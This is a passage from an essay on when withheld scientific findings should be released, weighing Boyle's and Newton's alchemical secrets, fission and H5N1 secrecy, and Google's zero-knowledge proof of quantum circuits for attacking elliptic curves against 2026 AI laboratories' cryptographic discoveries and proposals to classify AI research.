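|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Logical qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

Trail of Bits had found errors in the program that Google used to test its circuits, but had made no discovery in quantum computing. One error let a circuit use resource-intensive Toffoli gates without the program counting them, and another let it perform steps that are impossible on a quantum computer. The forged circuit really used almost six million Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as either of Google's circuits, and could not have run on any quantum machine, but Google's original checking software accepted the proof.

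The mathematics of the zero-knowledge proof was sound. It showed that a certain program had run and produced particular numbers, but the program had bugs, so the numbers could be false. An expert would have been suspicious of a claim of zero Toffoli gates, but a forger could have claimed a believable number instead.

Google fixed the program, and Trail of Bits stressed that the company's scientific claims were unaffected. There is no sign that Google had exploited the bugs, and it had good reason not to, since it had published the program for others to inspect. Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had released a well-documented simulator and clear instructions. An organisation that keeps a finding secret should be as open as possible about the software it uses to prove that the finding exists.

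Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs shift the need for trust rather than remove it. The proof lets readers trust the test program, the compiler that translated it and the proof system instead of Google's quantum researchers. This is still an improvement, because outsiders can inspect all three, and one outsider did. Trail of Bits also argued that such a proof can show people why a repair is urgent but cannot replace eventually publishing the details, since defenders use them too.

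### What the December announcement could have included

Anthropic and OpenAI published neither a hash nor a proof with their statement of 5 December. A hash would have been easier to add. Each company could have hashed its technical report together with a random number and printed the result at the end of the statement. Attackers would have learned nothing from it. Releasing the reports and random numbers later would let anyone check what each company knew that day. Proving that they knew it earlier would still depend on the government's copies, and, as with Boyle's sealed paper, the public has to trust whoever keeps them.

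Proving that the weaknesses are real is harder. If an attack is practical, an outsider could create a fresh key and challenge the company to break it, as in a mathematical duel. This would be convincing, but the choice of key would reveal which algorithm is vulnerable. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this. Independent cryptographers could create fresh keys for ten widely used algorithms, and the company could prove that it had broken at least one of them without revealing which.

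If the attacks need too much computing power to run, the company could not show a broken key. It would have to prove how much computing power they need, as Google did, which is possible only if it can test the important steps separately. Designing such a proof takes time, and a mistake in the test program could make a false claim look certain, so outside experts should inspect the program before anyone relies on the result.

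## Deciding when secrecy should end

A laboratory that withholds a finding has to decide when to release it. It can set a deadline or wait until defenders have a remedy. But many secrets get out before the holder is ready, because someone leaks them or makes the same discovery independently. An individual holder may also die and leave others to work out what he wanted, as Boyle did.

### Boyle's recipes after his death

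Boyle died at the end of December 1691 and left his papers for three men to inspect. The Newton Project's *Catalogue Entry* for a letter of July 1692 names them as the philosopher John Locke, Edmund Dickinson and the chemist Daniel Coxe. The papers included alchemical recipes, one of which combined mercury with a red earth and was supposed to multiply gold.

Boyle had already given Newton this recipe, on certain conditions. Newton heard that Locke had written to ask for some of the red earth, and concluded Locke must have the recipe too. That July, Newton feared two of the recipe's three parts had fallen out of his pocket, and Locke sent him copies of two of Boyle's papers. Brewster, in his 1855 biography *Memoirs of the Life, Writings, and Discoveries of Sir Isaac Newton*, thought it obvious that both men wanted to multiply gold. Newton's reply of 2 August suggests that he had little hope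 of doing so.

According to a note in the recipe's margin, the mercury from the first stage would grow hot when mixed with gold. Newton inferred that Boyle had based his 1676 paper on this recipe, though Hunter traces the earlier mercury to Starkey. Newton found no evidence that Boyle had ever tried the whole process or seen anyone succeed with it. When Newton raised this, Boyle admitted it but assured him that a certain gentleman was making good progress.

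The recipe had also leaked while Boyle was alive. Newton knew of a company of chemists in London who were working on it, and Boyle acknowledged that it had passed among several others. Boyle may not have been its first owner either. In *Roth Mallor's Work*, a manuscript of about 1692, Newton copied out the first and third stages of what seems to be the same process from a tract that Erasmus Rothmaler, an obscure German alchemist, had sent to Boyle.

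The leak did some good because it produced the evidence that Boyle's silence had kept from people. Two of the London chemists had given up and found other ways to earn a living. The third, their leader, was still at work and deep in debt. Newton advised Locke not to rush into spending money on the process. Newton himself planned to wait until somebody succeeded, and to try at most the first stage in the meantime.

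Newton also complained that it was odd of Boyle to press a secret recipe on him, make him accept conditions and then withhold part of it, though Newton had praised Boyle's silence in 1676. He argued that Boyle had broken the bargain and so released him from his promises, although he might be reluctant to use that freedom. He asked Locke what conditions Boyle had imposed on him, and whether Locke had received anything beyond the three written parts.

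Boyle had given Newton plainer instructions about two other experiments, which Newton was to publish after Boyle's death. Newton had not tried them, but he thought one might be useful in medicine, and he asked Locke to print both without revealing that they had come through Newton. Even with clear instructions, publication depended on the goodwill of the person who received them.

A laboratory can lose the people who understand a secret when they resign or when another company buys the laboratory. It can avoid the confusion that surrounded Boyle's secrets by keeping one complete copy of each finding, recording what every recipient has promised, and naming the person who will take over the decision to publish.

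John Wallis warned Newton about the risks of delay in a letter of 30 April 1695, which Brewster printed in an appendix. Newton had told him that he dared not yet publish his treatise on light and colours, in case it caused him trouble. Wallis answered that the work would be lost if Newton died or the papers caught fire, and that somebody might publish scraps of it as their own. He reminded Newton that he had kept his fluxions back for about thirty years, and that the world had meanwhile adopted Leibniz's calculus.

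Newton published the *Opticks* in 1704, the year after Wallis died. Wallis had urged him to publish but never published his own code-breaking methods, which would have helped an enemy. Newton's optics endangered nobody, so his delay had drawbacks and no public benefit.

### How often people make the same discovery

Calculus is the best-known of many cases of independent discovery. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made separately. Robert Merton, the sociologist who had described openness as a norm of science, later studied 264 cases with Elinor Barber. He reported in 1961 that 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four and 17 had five or more. The discoveries came within a year of each other in about a fifth of the cases and at least ten years apart in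 about a third.

These lists show that rediscovery is common, but not how likely it is for any particular finding. Ogburn, Thomas and Merton collected cases of rediscovery and did not count the discoveries that only one person made. They also had to judge whether two discoveries were the same and whether the second discoverer had heard of the first, which contemporaries could not settle even for Newton and Leibniz. Publication also distorts the intervals between discovery and rediscovery, because people stop looking for a result once it is well known, so many later rediscoveries never happen.

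Merton used this last point to argue that most discoveries made by one person would also have been made by others if the first discoverer had not published. That is plausible, and scientists often abandon work when a rival publishes first. But the argument is hard to test, because anyone can claim that somebody else was about to make almost any discovery.

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price tried to estimate the number of single discoveries. He imagined a thousand people, each blindly picking one of a thousand apples. On average, 368 apples would have no takers, 368 would have one, 184 would have two and 61 would have three. The last two numbers are close to Merton's counts of 179 discoveries made twice and 51 made three times. If discovery worked like this, people would make about 40 per cent of all discoveries more than once. However, the match depends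 on choosing equal numbers of people and apples, and Merton's list was not a random sample.

### A simple model of the wait

A laboratory needs to estimate how long its own secret will last. Suppose that *n* groups are looking for the same finding independently, and that each would need *T* years on average. Suppose also that a group's chance of success in the next month never changes, however long it has been trying. Waiting times then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution, and the chance that one group has still not succeeded after *t* years is e^(−t/T). The chance that none of them has is:

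(e^(−t/T))ⁿ = e^(−nt/T)

This is the formula for a single group that needs only *T*/*n* years on average, so the first success comes after an average of *T*/*n* years. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows *T* for a real secret:

| Situation | Groups | Average time for one group | Average wait for the first success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before any announcement | 5 | 10 years | 2 years |
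| An announcement attracts more groups | 20 | 10 years | 6 months |
| It also halves the time each group needs | 20 | 5 years | 3 months |

Actual times vary widely around these averages. Even with five groups and a two-year average, the chance that somebody succeeds within six months is 22 per cent. In the last row, the chance that the secret lasts a full year is below 2 per cent.

The model overstates the effect of adding groups when they are not independent. Twenty teams that read the same papers and use the same AI model may all get stuck in the same place, which makes them closer to three or four independent teams. The model also leaves out preparation time. If every group needs at least four months to learn the subject and run the calculations, even a thousand groups cannot finish in three months. Finally, a constant monthly chance of success fits poorly when research builds on earlier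 steps or tools suddenly improve.

The first group to rediscover a withheld finding may also keep it secret. An intelligence agency or a criminal would have good reason to do so, and an attacker may therefore have the finding before its original holder hears that anyone has rediscovered it.

### The reproduction of Google's circuits

Google's withheld circuits for attacking elliptic curves are a rough test of the model. In a blog post of 1 June, *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Craig Gidney (2026) writes that about a year earlier he found a way to cut the resources needed for the attack roughly tenfold and intended to publish it as usual. Colleagues objected that it might help attackers more than defenders if quantum computers arrived within a few years. Gidney thought this unlikely but put the chance above 10 per cent, which he considered high enough for people responsible for security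 to take seriously. They compromised on a zero-knowledge proof, released at the end of March, and did not expect the secret to last the year.

Google's secrecy lasted two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published complete circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). His circuits use about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and between 6.5 and 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. He tested them on 10,000 random inputs and released the code. He followed the field's older practice of making results reproducible, without disputing Google's reasons for secrecy at length.

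He took the main idea from one of Google's own papers. Adding two points on the curve requires division, which earlier circuits performed with a version of Euclid's algorithm that carried extra numbers through every step. The Google paper, about a different quantum algorithm, had split this work between two circuits. The first runs the basic algorithm and records each operation it performs, such as swapping two numbers or halving one. The second replays the record to obtain the answer. This saves memory and lets the circuit multiply numbers in place and skip several other multiplications.

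Gidney and his colleagues knew about this weakness. The paper had come out four months before the proof, and anyone who read both could "put two and two together." Circuits share parts such as adders and multipliers, so a technique that improves an attack usually improves harmless programs too. To keep the attack secret, Google would also have had to hold back its other work on multiplication.

The dates fit the idea that announcing a secret result leads others to find it sooner. For about ten months after Gidney's discovery, nobody published circuits as good as his. Schrottenloher then did so within two months of the announcement. But Schrottenloher was already an expert on the problem, and the paper containing the main idea had come out only halfway through those twelve months. A single case cannot separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of that paper.

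### Gidney's three objections

Gidney concluded that announcing a result by zero-knowledge proof is a bad strategy. His first reason was that refusing to share a solution attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thought publicity could increase the number of people working on one of its problems a hundredfold.

Later events support him. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that Gidney attributes directly to Google's paper. More than a hundred people, helped by general-purpose AI agents, competed to improve a circuit for adding points. A program checked each entry and scored it by multiplying the number of qubits by the average number of Toffoli gates, with lower scores better. The starting circuit scored 10.75 billion. By 26 July the best entry scored 1.50 billion, half of Google's 2.99 billion.

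The contest's task was easier than Google's because it supplied one of the two points as ordinary data. Long and colleagues therefore built a version suited to the full attack. It needed 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, fewer of both than either of Google's circuits, and gave the right answer on 99.8 per cent of 100,000 random inputs. They don't claim that it strictly beats Google's circuits, since the two groups counted resources and errors differently. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) describes another open circuit, which made no errors in 100,000 new tests and was also below the limits for Google's low-gate design. Google published only upper limits, so its real circuits may be somewhat better than these comparisons suggest.

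The contest is weaker evidence of independent rediscovery. Its participants built on Google's record-and-replay idea and on other public circuits, and Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-authored both Google's paper and the report on the contest. There is no sign that he passed on anything secret, and the contestants' code is public. The contest mainly shows how quickly a crowd using AI agents can improve a circuit once it has a clear target and an automatic test.

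Gidney's second objection is that knowing a solution exists can be most of the help a rival needs. He cites the mathematician George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. People who know a smaller circuit exists do not waste months wondering whether they have reached the limit. A reader of Aaronson's blog recalled a similar case from 2017, when researchers announced an attack on ordinary cryptography but withheld the details. By the reader's account, somebody else worked out the attack within a week.

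The third objection is that a proof can endanger the people who know the secret. It hides the solution but reveals who has it, and therefore whom to threaten. Gidney argues that this danger exists only in a world that already has powerful quantum computers, where an attack that needs fewer computing resources would be immediately useful. A company that announced a practical attack on today's computers would face the danger at once, and thieves or spies might target its staff and servers. Such pressure does not seem to have contributed to the loss of Google's secret.

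Gidney concluded that "We should just publish openly." His three objections apply only to announcing that one has a secret, so a holder who said nothing would avoid all of them. But defenders would then get no warning. A warning draws attention to the finding and shortens the time it stays secret, so the people who need to act should be ready to start when the warning comes out.

### What a short delay is worth

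One reply to Gidney is that even two months can be valuable if defenders use them. Suppose a company can fix a software flaw in six weeks. A two-month delay then protects every customer who installs the fix promptly. But if a cryptographic standard has a weakness and replacing the algorithm everywhere takes five years at a steady pace, only about 3 per cent of the work would be done in two months, so the delay would help very little.

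Babbush and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from slow repairs. They noted that the wait before disclosing a flaw is usually a few months, but is often longer when the flaw is in hardware or fixing it requires changing a technical standard. Elliptic-curve cryptography is at least as hard to replace, so they considered withholding the circuits consistent with this practice. Defenders would benefit from longer secrecy, but that doesn't make a secret last, and Google's ended long before most users could have switched.

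The delay probably made very little difference to anyone's safety. No existing quantum computer could run the circuits, so attackers lost nothing by waiting two months. Defenders needed the resource estimates, which Google had published from the start. Marin Ivezic, a consultant who sells advice on moving to quantum-resistant systems, argues in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) that Schrottenloher's open version was more useful to defenders because they could check it themselves.

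Aaronson was at first more sympathetic to secrecy. Google's choice reminded him of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, the physicists who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the result. The security experts he most respected told him that decades of experience favored publication. They said that if publication frightened people who were still using vulnerable systems, perhaps those people needed to be frightened.

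Gidney and these experts are persuasive about attacks that nobody can yet carry out. But if an attack works on ordinary computers, a few weeks of secrecy might protect the banks and software companies that can respond fastest, even if it doesn't help the others.

### When AI systems do the rediscovering

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reported on his blog that month. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square table of numbers like the better-known determinant but without the minus signs. The proofs establish that no method can compute the permanent using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

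The two proofs probably came on the same day because both companies' models had recently become good enough, and both companies were trying them on famous problems. If each group had had a small, constant chance of success since the 1970s, the timing would be an extraordinary coincidence. How long a secret lasts may therefore depend less on the number of rivals than on the abilities of the models they use. A new generation of models could reduce *T* from decades to months for every group at once.

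The case is limited evidence because the two releases may not have been independent. OpenAI may have had its proof ready and published it when it heard the news, or the news may have helped it finish. Everyone also knew the question, whereas an attacker may not know which of a thousand algorithms has a flaw. But the two companies' separate cryptographic findings in December suggest that rediscovery also happens when nobody has announced what to look for.

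### Choosing an exit rule

The simplest way to end a secret is to set a date in advance. Outsiders can check whether the holder has kept to it, and defenders know how long they have. The date should depend on how long a repair takes and how soon others are likely to make the discovery. If the repair would take longer than the secret can last, a later date makes people feel safer without protecting them, and the holder should help the most exposed users first. A fixed date has failed if the holder keeps extending it, or keeps waiting for it after someone else has published the finding.

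A trigger ties release to an event, such as the repair of the most important systems, publication by someone else, or evidence that attackers are using the finding. Schrottenloher's paper would have been a sensible trigger for Google. After it appeared, keeping the original circuits secret protected very little, and releasing them would have let people check the hashes.

A trigger for ending secrecy must be observable and likely to happen. Descartes died still waiting for the Church to change its position, and Boyle could have waited just as long for Newton's true Hermetic philosopher. A trigger that requires every user to install a repair is useless, because some never will. A trigger also fails if nobody is responsible for watching for it, or if the people keeping the secret cannot say what would persuade them to release it.

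Periodic review suits findings whose danger is hard to predict. Reviewers could ask, perhaps every three months, how far the repair has progressed and whether others are close to the same finding. An AI laboratory can partly answer the second question by giving the problem, without the solution, to the best publicly available model. If the model finds the attack, other people probably can too, and continued secrecy would protect little. The laboratory learns less if the model fails, because a determined attacker might give it better instructions or more computing power.

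Renewing secrecy at each review can become a habit. The holder knows more about the harm that release might cause than about the people whom secrecy leaves exposed, and nobody is blamed for waiting another three months. Reviewers who renew every secret for the same reasons each time are no longer reviewing anything. A final date that only someone outside the laboratory can extend would force them to make a fresh case for secrecy.

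## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An AI laboratory differs from a seventeenth-century natural philosopher in ways that make some of the early lessons unreliable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and concluded that differences can be instructive too, because it is useful to learn that a policy that once worked would fail for AI. The same is true of the seventeenth-century comparison, and each difference weakens only some of its lessons.

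### A working tool instead of a recipe

Boyle could reveal much about his mercury because his readers still had to make it themselves. Chemistry depended on skills that people learned at the furnace and rarely wrote down, and even full instructions often failed. Boyle published a detailed description of his air pump in 1660, but the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer found nobody in the following decade who built a working one from the text alone.

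A model supplies skill as well as knowledge. The Anthropic engineers who asked for an exploit one evening and had it the next morning did not need to know how to write one. Leaving out the recipe protected Boyle's secret from anyone who lacked his experience, but it protects much less if a reader can ask a model to fill in the missing steps.

How well the comparison holds depends on the field. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that AI is pushing the cost of a new hypothesis towards zero, while physical experiments remain slow and expensive. They expect faster progress in fields where a computer can check the answer. Cryptography and software are such fields. Someone who wants a toxin or a virus still has to make it in a laboratory, so Boyle's experience remains a better guide to that kind of research.

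A company can also switch its model off, as Anthropic did in June, but it loses that control if someone steals the model's parameters and runs a copy elsewhere. The thief would get everything the model can do, including abilities its owner has not yet discovered, whereas someone who stole Boyle's recipe would have had only one process.

### Harm that copies itself

Every shot aimed with Tartaglia's tables would have needed a gun, powder and a crew. Software can spread without further materials or labor. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a secret tool that the NSA had built to break into Windows computers. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many people had not installed it. In May somebody used the tool in WannaCry, a program that spread by itself and hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. It disrupted hospitals across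 England.

Such speed weakens the case for publishing first and correcting mistakes later. When Oldenburg printed Fairfax's theory about the swallowed bullets, London's anatomists had months to notice the error, and nobody was hurt in the meantime. The Mint could take decades to remove clipped coins because clippers worked one coin at a time. But WannaCry doesn't support secrecy either. Windows users had no fix while the NSA kept the flaw to itself, and the agency reportedly warned Microsoft only after learning that it had lost the tool.

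### Rivals with large budgets

Wallis kept his code-breaking methods to himself for half a century, at a time when few people in Europe had both the talent to match him and a reason to try. An AI laboratory's rivals are companies and states that can hire talented people and buy computing power, and their AI systems may repeat a discovery with little human help.

Much of this work is also hard to see from outside. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study of the new methods used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s, a type of specialised AI chip. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But researchers need many more chips to confirm that a promising idea works at full scale, so an outsider is more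 likely to notice the later stages.

The NSA's request that American companies pause their cryptographic research shows how restraint can shrink a lead over such rivals. According to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, one source said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. The source added that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and the general gap also holds for cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead.

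Secrecy is easier to arrange now in one way, because fewer parties have to agree to it. The NSA could halt much of the leading American AI work by persuading three companies, whereas Europe's alchemists worked in private rooms under dozens of rulers. The seventeenth-century record may therefore make an agreement among rivals look harder to reach than it is today, though an agreement among American companies would not constrain anyone in China.

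### Danger that an experiment can measure

Newton inferred from other alchemists' silence that Boyle's mercury might be dangerous. An AI laboratory can test for danger directly by giving its model the dangerous task and observing the result. One of the better arguments against Boyle's secrecy was that it kept others from discovering that they had nothing to fear. That argument is weaker for AI, because a laboratory can test many of its own fears without publishing anything.

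Some legislators want the government to run such tests as well. The ATOMIC Act, introduced in July, would direct the US Department of Energy to evaluate the most advanced AI systems for nuclear-related risks (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026).

A company that tests an AI model for dangerous knowledge may be legally barred from sharing the results. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is classified as soon as anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory, and that this law may well apply to AI models. A company that tested its model by asking for a bomb design could therefore create classified information that it was not free to discuss. Outsiders would know that the test had been done but would have to trust the company about the result.

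### Investors and courts instead of patrons

Boyle lived on the income from his estates, and nobody could dismiss him for publishing or for keeping quiet. Philosophers with less money depended on patrons, and all of them depended on their reputations. The Royal Society's Council vouched for Oldenburg's honesty to people who knew him. An AI company's managers can be replaced and its investors expect a return, so the good character of the person who made a promise is weaker evidence that the company will keep it.

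Outsiders now have more ways to force a company to disclose information than the seventeenth-century cases suggest. Courts and regulators can demand documents and sworn testimony. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified in a lawsuit about another matter, which is how the public knows how often the committee formally asked for a delay. Nobody had comparable means of finding out what Boyle had left out of his paper.

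Some of this new supervision is secret, however. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models." He could not establish why the administration keeps this quiet. A company whose model is rejected or pulled back does answer to officials, but its customers cannot tell what the officials objected to or whether the company fixed it.

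### The secrets that historians never see

The early modern evidence is itself also incomplete, because historians learn about a secret when somebody leaks it, quarrels over it or leaves papers behind. A craftsman who died without revealing a process may have left no trace that he had one.

The effect can be large. Suppose that natural philosophers kept 100 secrets and that 20 of them ended in a leak or a quarrel. Suppose also that half of those 20 left documents a historian can find, but only 5 per cent of the other 80 did. The historian then finds 10 troubled secrets and 4 quiet ones:

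10 / (10 + 4) ≈ 71 per cent

The historian would conclude that most secrets end badly, although only a fifth of them did. These numbers are invented, and nobody can find the real ones, because that would require counting the secrets that left no trace.

When quiet cases come to light, it is often by accident. The Chamberlens' own forceps turned up in 1813 under the floor of an Essex house where the family had once lived. Records of well-connected people are also more likely to survive. Boyle, Newton and Oldenburg left large collections of letters that institutions preserved, while most dyers and gunfounders left no such collections.

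The record is therefore poor evidence of how often secrecy worked or how long a typical secret lasted, but much better evidence of how a particular method can fail. Kepler's misreading of Galileo's anagram is enough to show that an anagram can have two solutions, however many others caused no trouble.

Outsiders' knowledge of AI companies is selective too. It comes mostly from findings the companies chose to announce and stories employees chose to leak, so it leaves out any result that a company withheld completely and nobody leaked.

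### Fission, 1939 and 1940

Three later disputes resemble the AI case more closely in some respects. The physicists who tried to keep nuclear fission secret faced hostile states with large budgets, and they feared greater harm than any natural philosopher could have caused.

German chemists published the discovery of fission in January 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, then asked colleagues in the United States and France not to publish research on whether fission could start a chain reaction. This attempt at a voluntary agreement among competitors failed because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris would not join. The group published that spring, and the Americans soon did the same.

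Withholding research worked better in 1940, once the war had given the physicists a common enemy. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, quote a history of American classification by Arvin Quist on what was probably the most important paper withheld, which reported that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but they could never obtain enough of it. Publishing the paper might have corrected their error. Historians dispute how much the error mattered, since German officials may also have thought that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much.

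This is one of the best cases for withholding a finding, but its success depended on a rival's mistake. The same silence helped Flerov guess that the Americans were working on a bomb. Hatz's review also cites Katja Grace, who judged that Szilard had at best limited or ambiguous success, and Toby Ord, who argued that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. Ord pointed to Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb.

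Aaronson's comparison between Google's withheld circuits and the 1940 fission calculation by Frisch and Peierls is weak because fission is a poor guide to findings that defenders can use. Users of elliptic curves can move to another kind of cryptography, but no city could have protected itself by reading Frisch and Peierls. The security experts who favoured publishing were right about Google's circuits, but their experience comes mostly from systems that somebody can repair or replace, so it is little help in judging a finding for which no defence exists.

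### Influenza, 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That December a US government advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

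Boyle had reached the same compromise in 1676, but this time it lasted only a few months. The missing details could help influenza researchers and health agencies recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses, and officials found no workable way to share them with those groups alone. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured eventual publication in full. In March the board considered revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

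The influenza dispute fits AI better than Boyle's case because the researchers had tested the feared ability, at least in animals, and because the same details were useful for both attack and defence. It also suggests that a plan to withhold details needs a way of reaching qualified readers before the paper is ready. The group that tested DNA screening against AI-designed proteins had such an arrangement when it published in 2025. The influenza case fits software less well because copying the experiments required a specialised laboratory and the skill to use it.

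### Computer security

Computer security researchers have argued about openness for longer than AI researchers have. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the argument to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured the whole system. Cryptographers now assume that attackers know how a cipher works and keep only the key secret.

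Hall and colleagues concede that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy. A designer who does so may overestimate the system's security, and loses the help of outsiders who would have found its flaws. Those flaws exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and other designers can learn from the published ones.

For flaws that AI finds in software, this is a closer precedent than anything in the seventeenth century, because there are people to notify, tests that others can repeat and customary deadlines. Hall and colleagues also cite Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers repair it promptly. Anthropic's backlog of unrepaired flaws shows how easily developers can fall behind on repairs once models do the searching.

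Kerckhoffs's rule applies poorly to the model itself. The rule works because a key is small and easy to replace if it is lost. A company can train a new model after a theft, but the stolen copy will still work.

### Proposals to classify AI research

Some researchers want to replace voluntary withholding with a legal duty modeled on nuclear secrecy. Mark and Scher consider how Congress could give agencies a power over sensitive AI research similar to that in the Atomic Energy Act.

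Others would restrict the research by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and have an international body police the boundaries of restricted research. In an emergency, the head of that body could change those boundaries immediately, for up to thirty days. Scher lists 28 ways to check that countries are complying with such a treaty, including protection for whistleblowers and review of papers before publication.

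In the United States, the main legal obstacle to compulsory secrecy is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that block publication in advance. The objection has roots in Oldenburg's England, where the law required books to be licensed before printing until 1695. The jurist William Blackstone later defined liberty of the press as freedom from such restraints, and the US Supreme Court drew on his definition in 1931. Seventeenth-century natural philosophers had no such right, so their experience cannot show how compulsory secrecy would work where judges can strike it down.

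Three cases suggest how judges might treat classified AI research:

- In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test that Mark and Scher take from the case is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage."
- In 1979 a federal judge did block an article, in the magazine *The Progressive*, that claimed to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.
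- In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. A federal court agreed that the program was a form of speech, but the case did not produce a binding precedent.

Mark and Scher conclude that courts would presume a classification scheme for AI research to be unconstitutional unless the government had hard evidence of danger. As of September 2025, they had seen no demonstration of AI causing destruction. A tested attack on the digital signatures that banks use would be far stronger evidence than a general fear of superintelligence. An order covering one such finding should therefore have a better chance in court than a rule covering a whole field.

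Ordinary rule-making may also be too slow. Mark and Scher write that a major new regulation can need two government reviews of up to 90 days each, with 30 to 60 days of public comment between them. The process could take eight months, in a field where a three-month lead is valuable. They suggest that Congress exempt the agency from these steps, which would make it faster but also remove some checks on its mistakes.

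The NSA's proposed security clearances for cryptographic work would raise many of the same questions. Geo News notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and that its attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s failed. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own work if it were classified. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that large companies and independent experts think such controls would harm national security. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) argues that consumers, businesses and the government will be more exposed if researchers cannot look for weaknesses.

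These critics are right that secrecy alone would protect less in AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Someone who learned how to build a bomb still needed enriched uranium or plutonium, and governments could guard the material even after the idea had leaked. Mark and Scher acknowledge that AI may have no equivalent barrier. Chips come closest, but an attack on a cipher may need no more computing power than a customer can rent.
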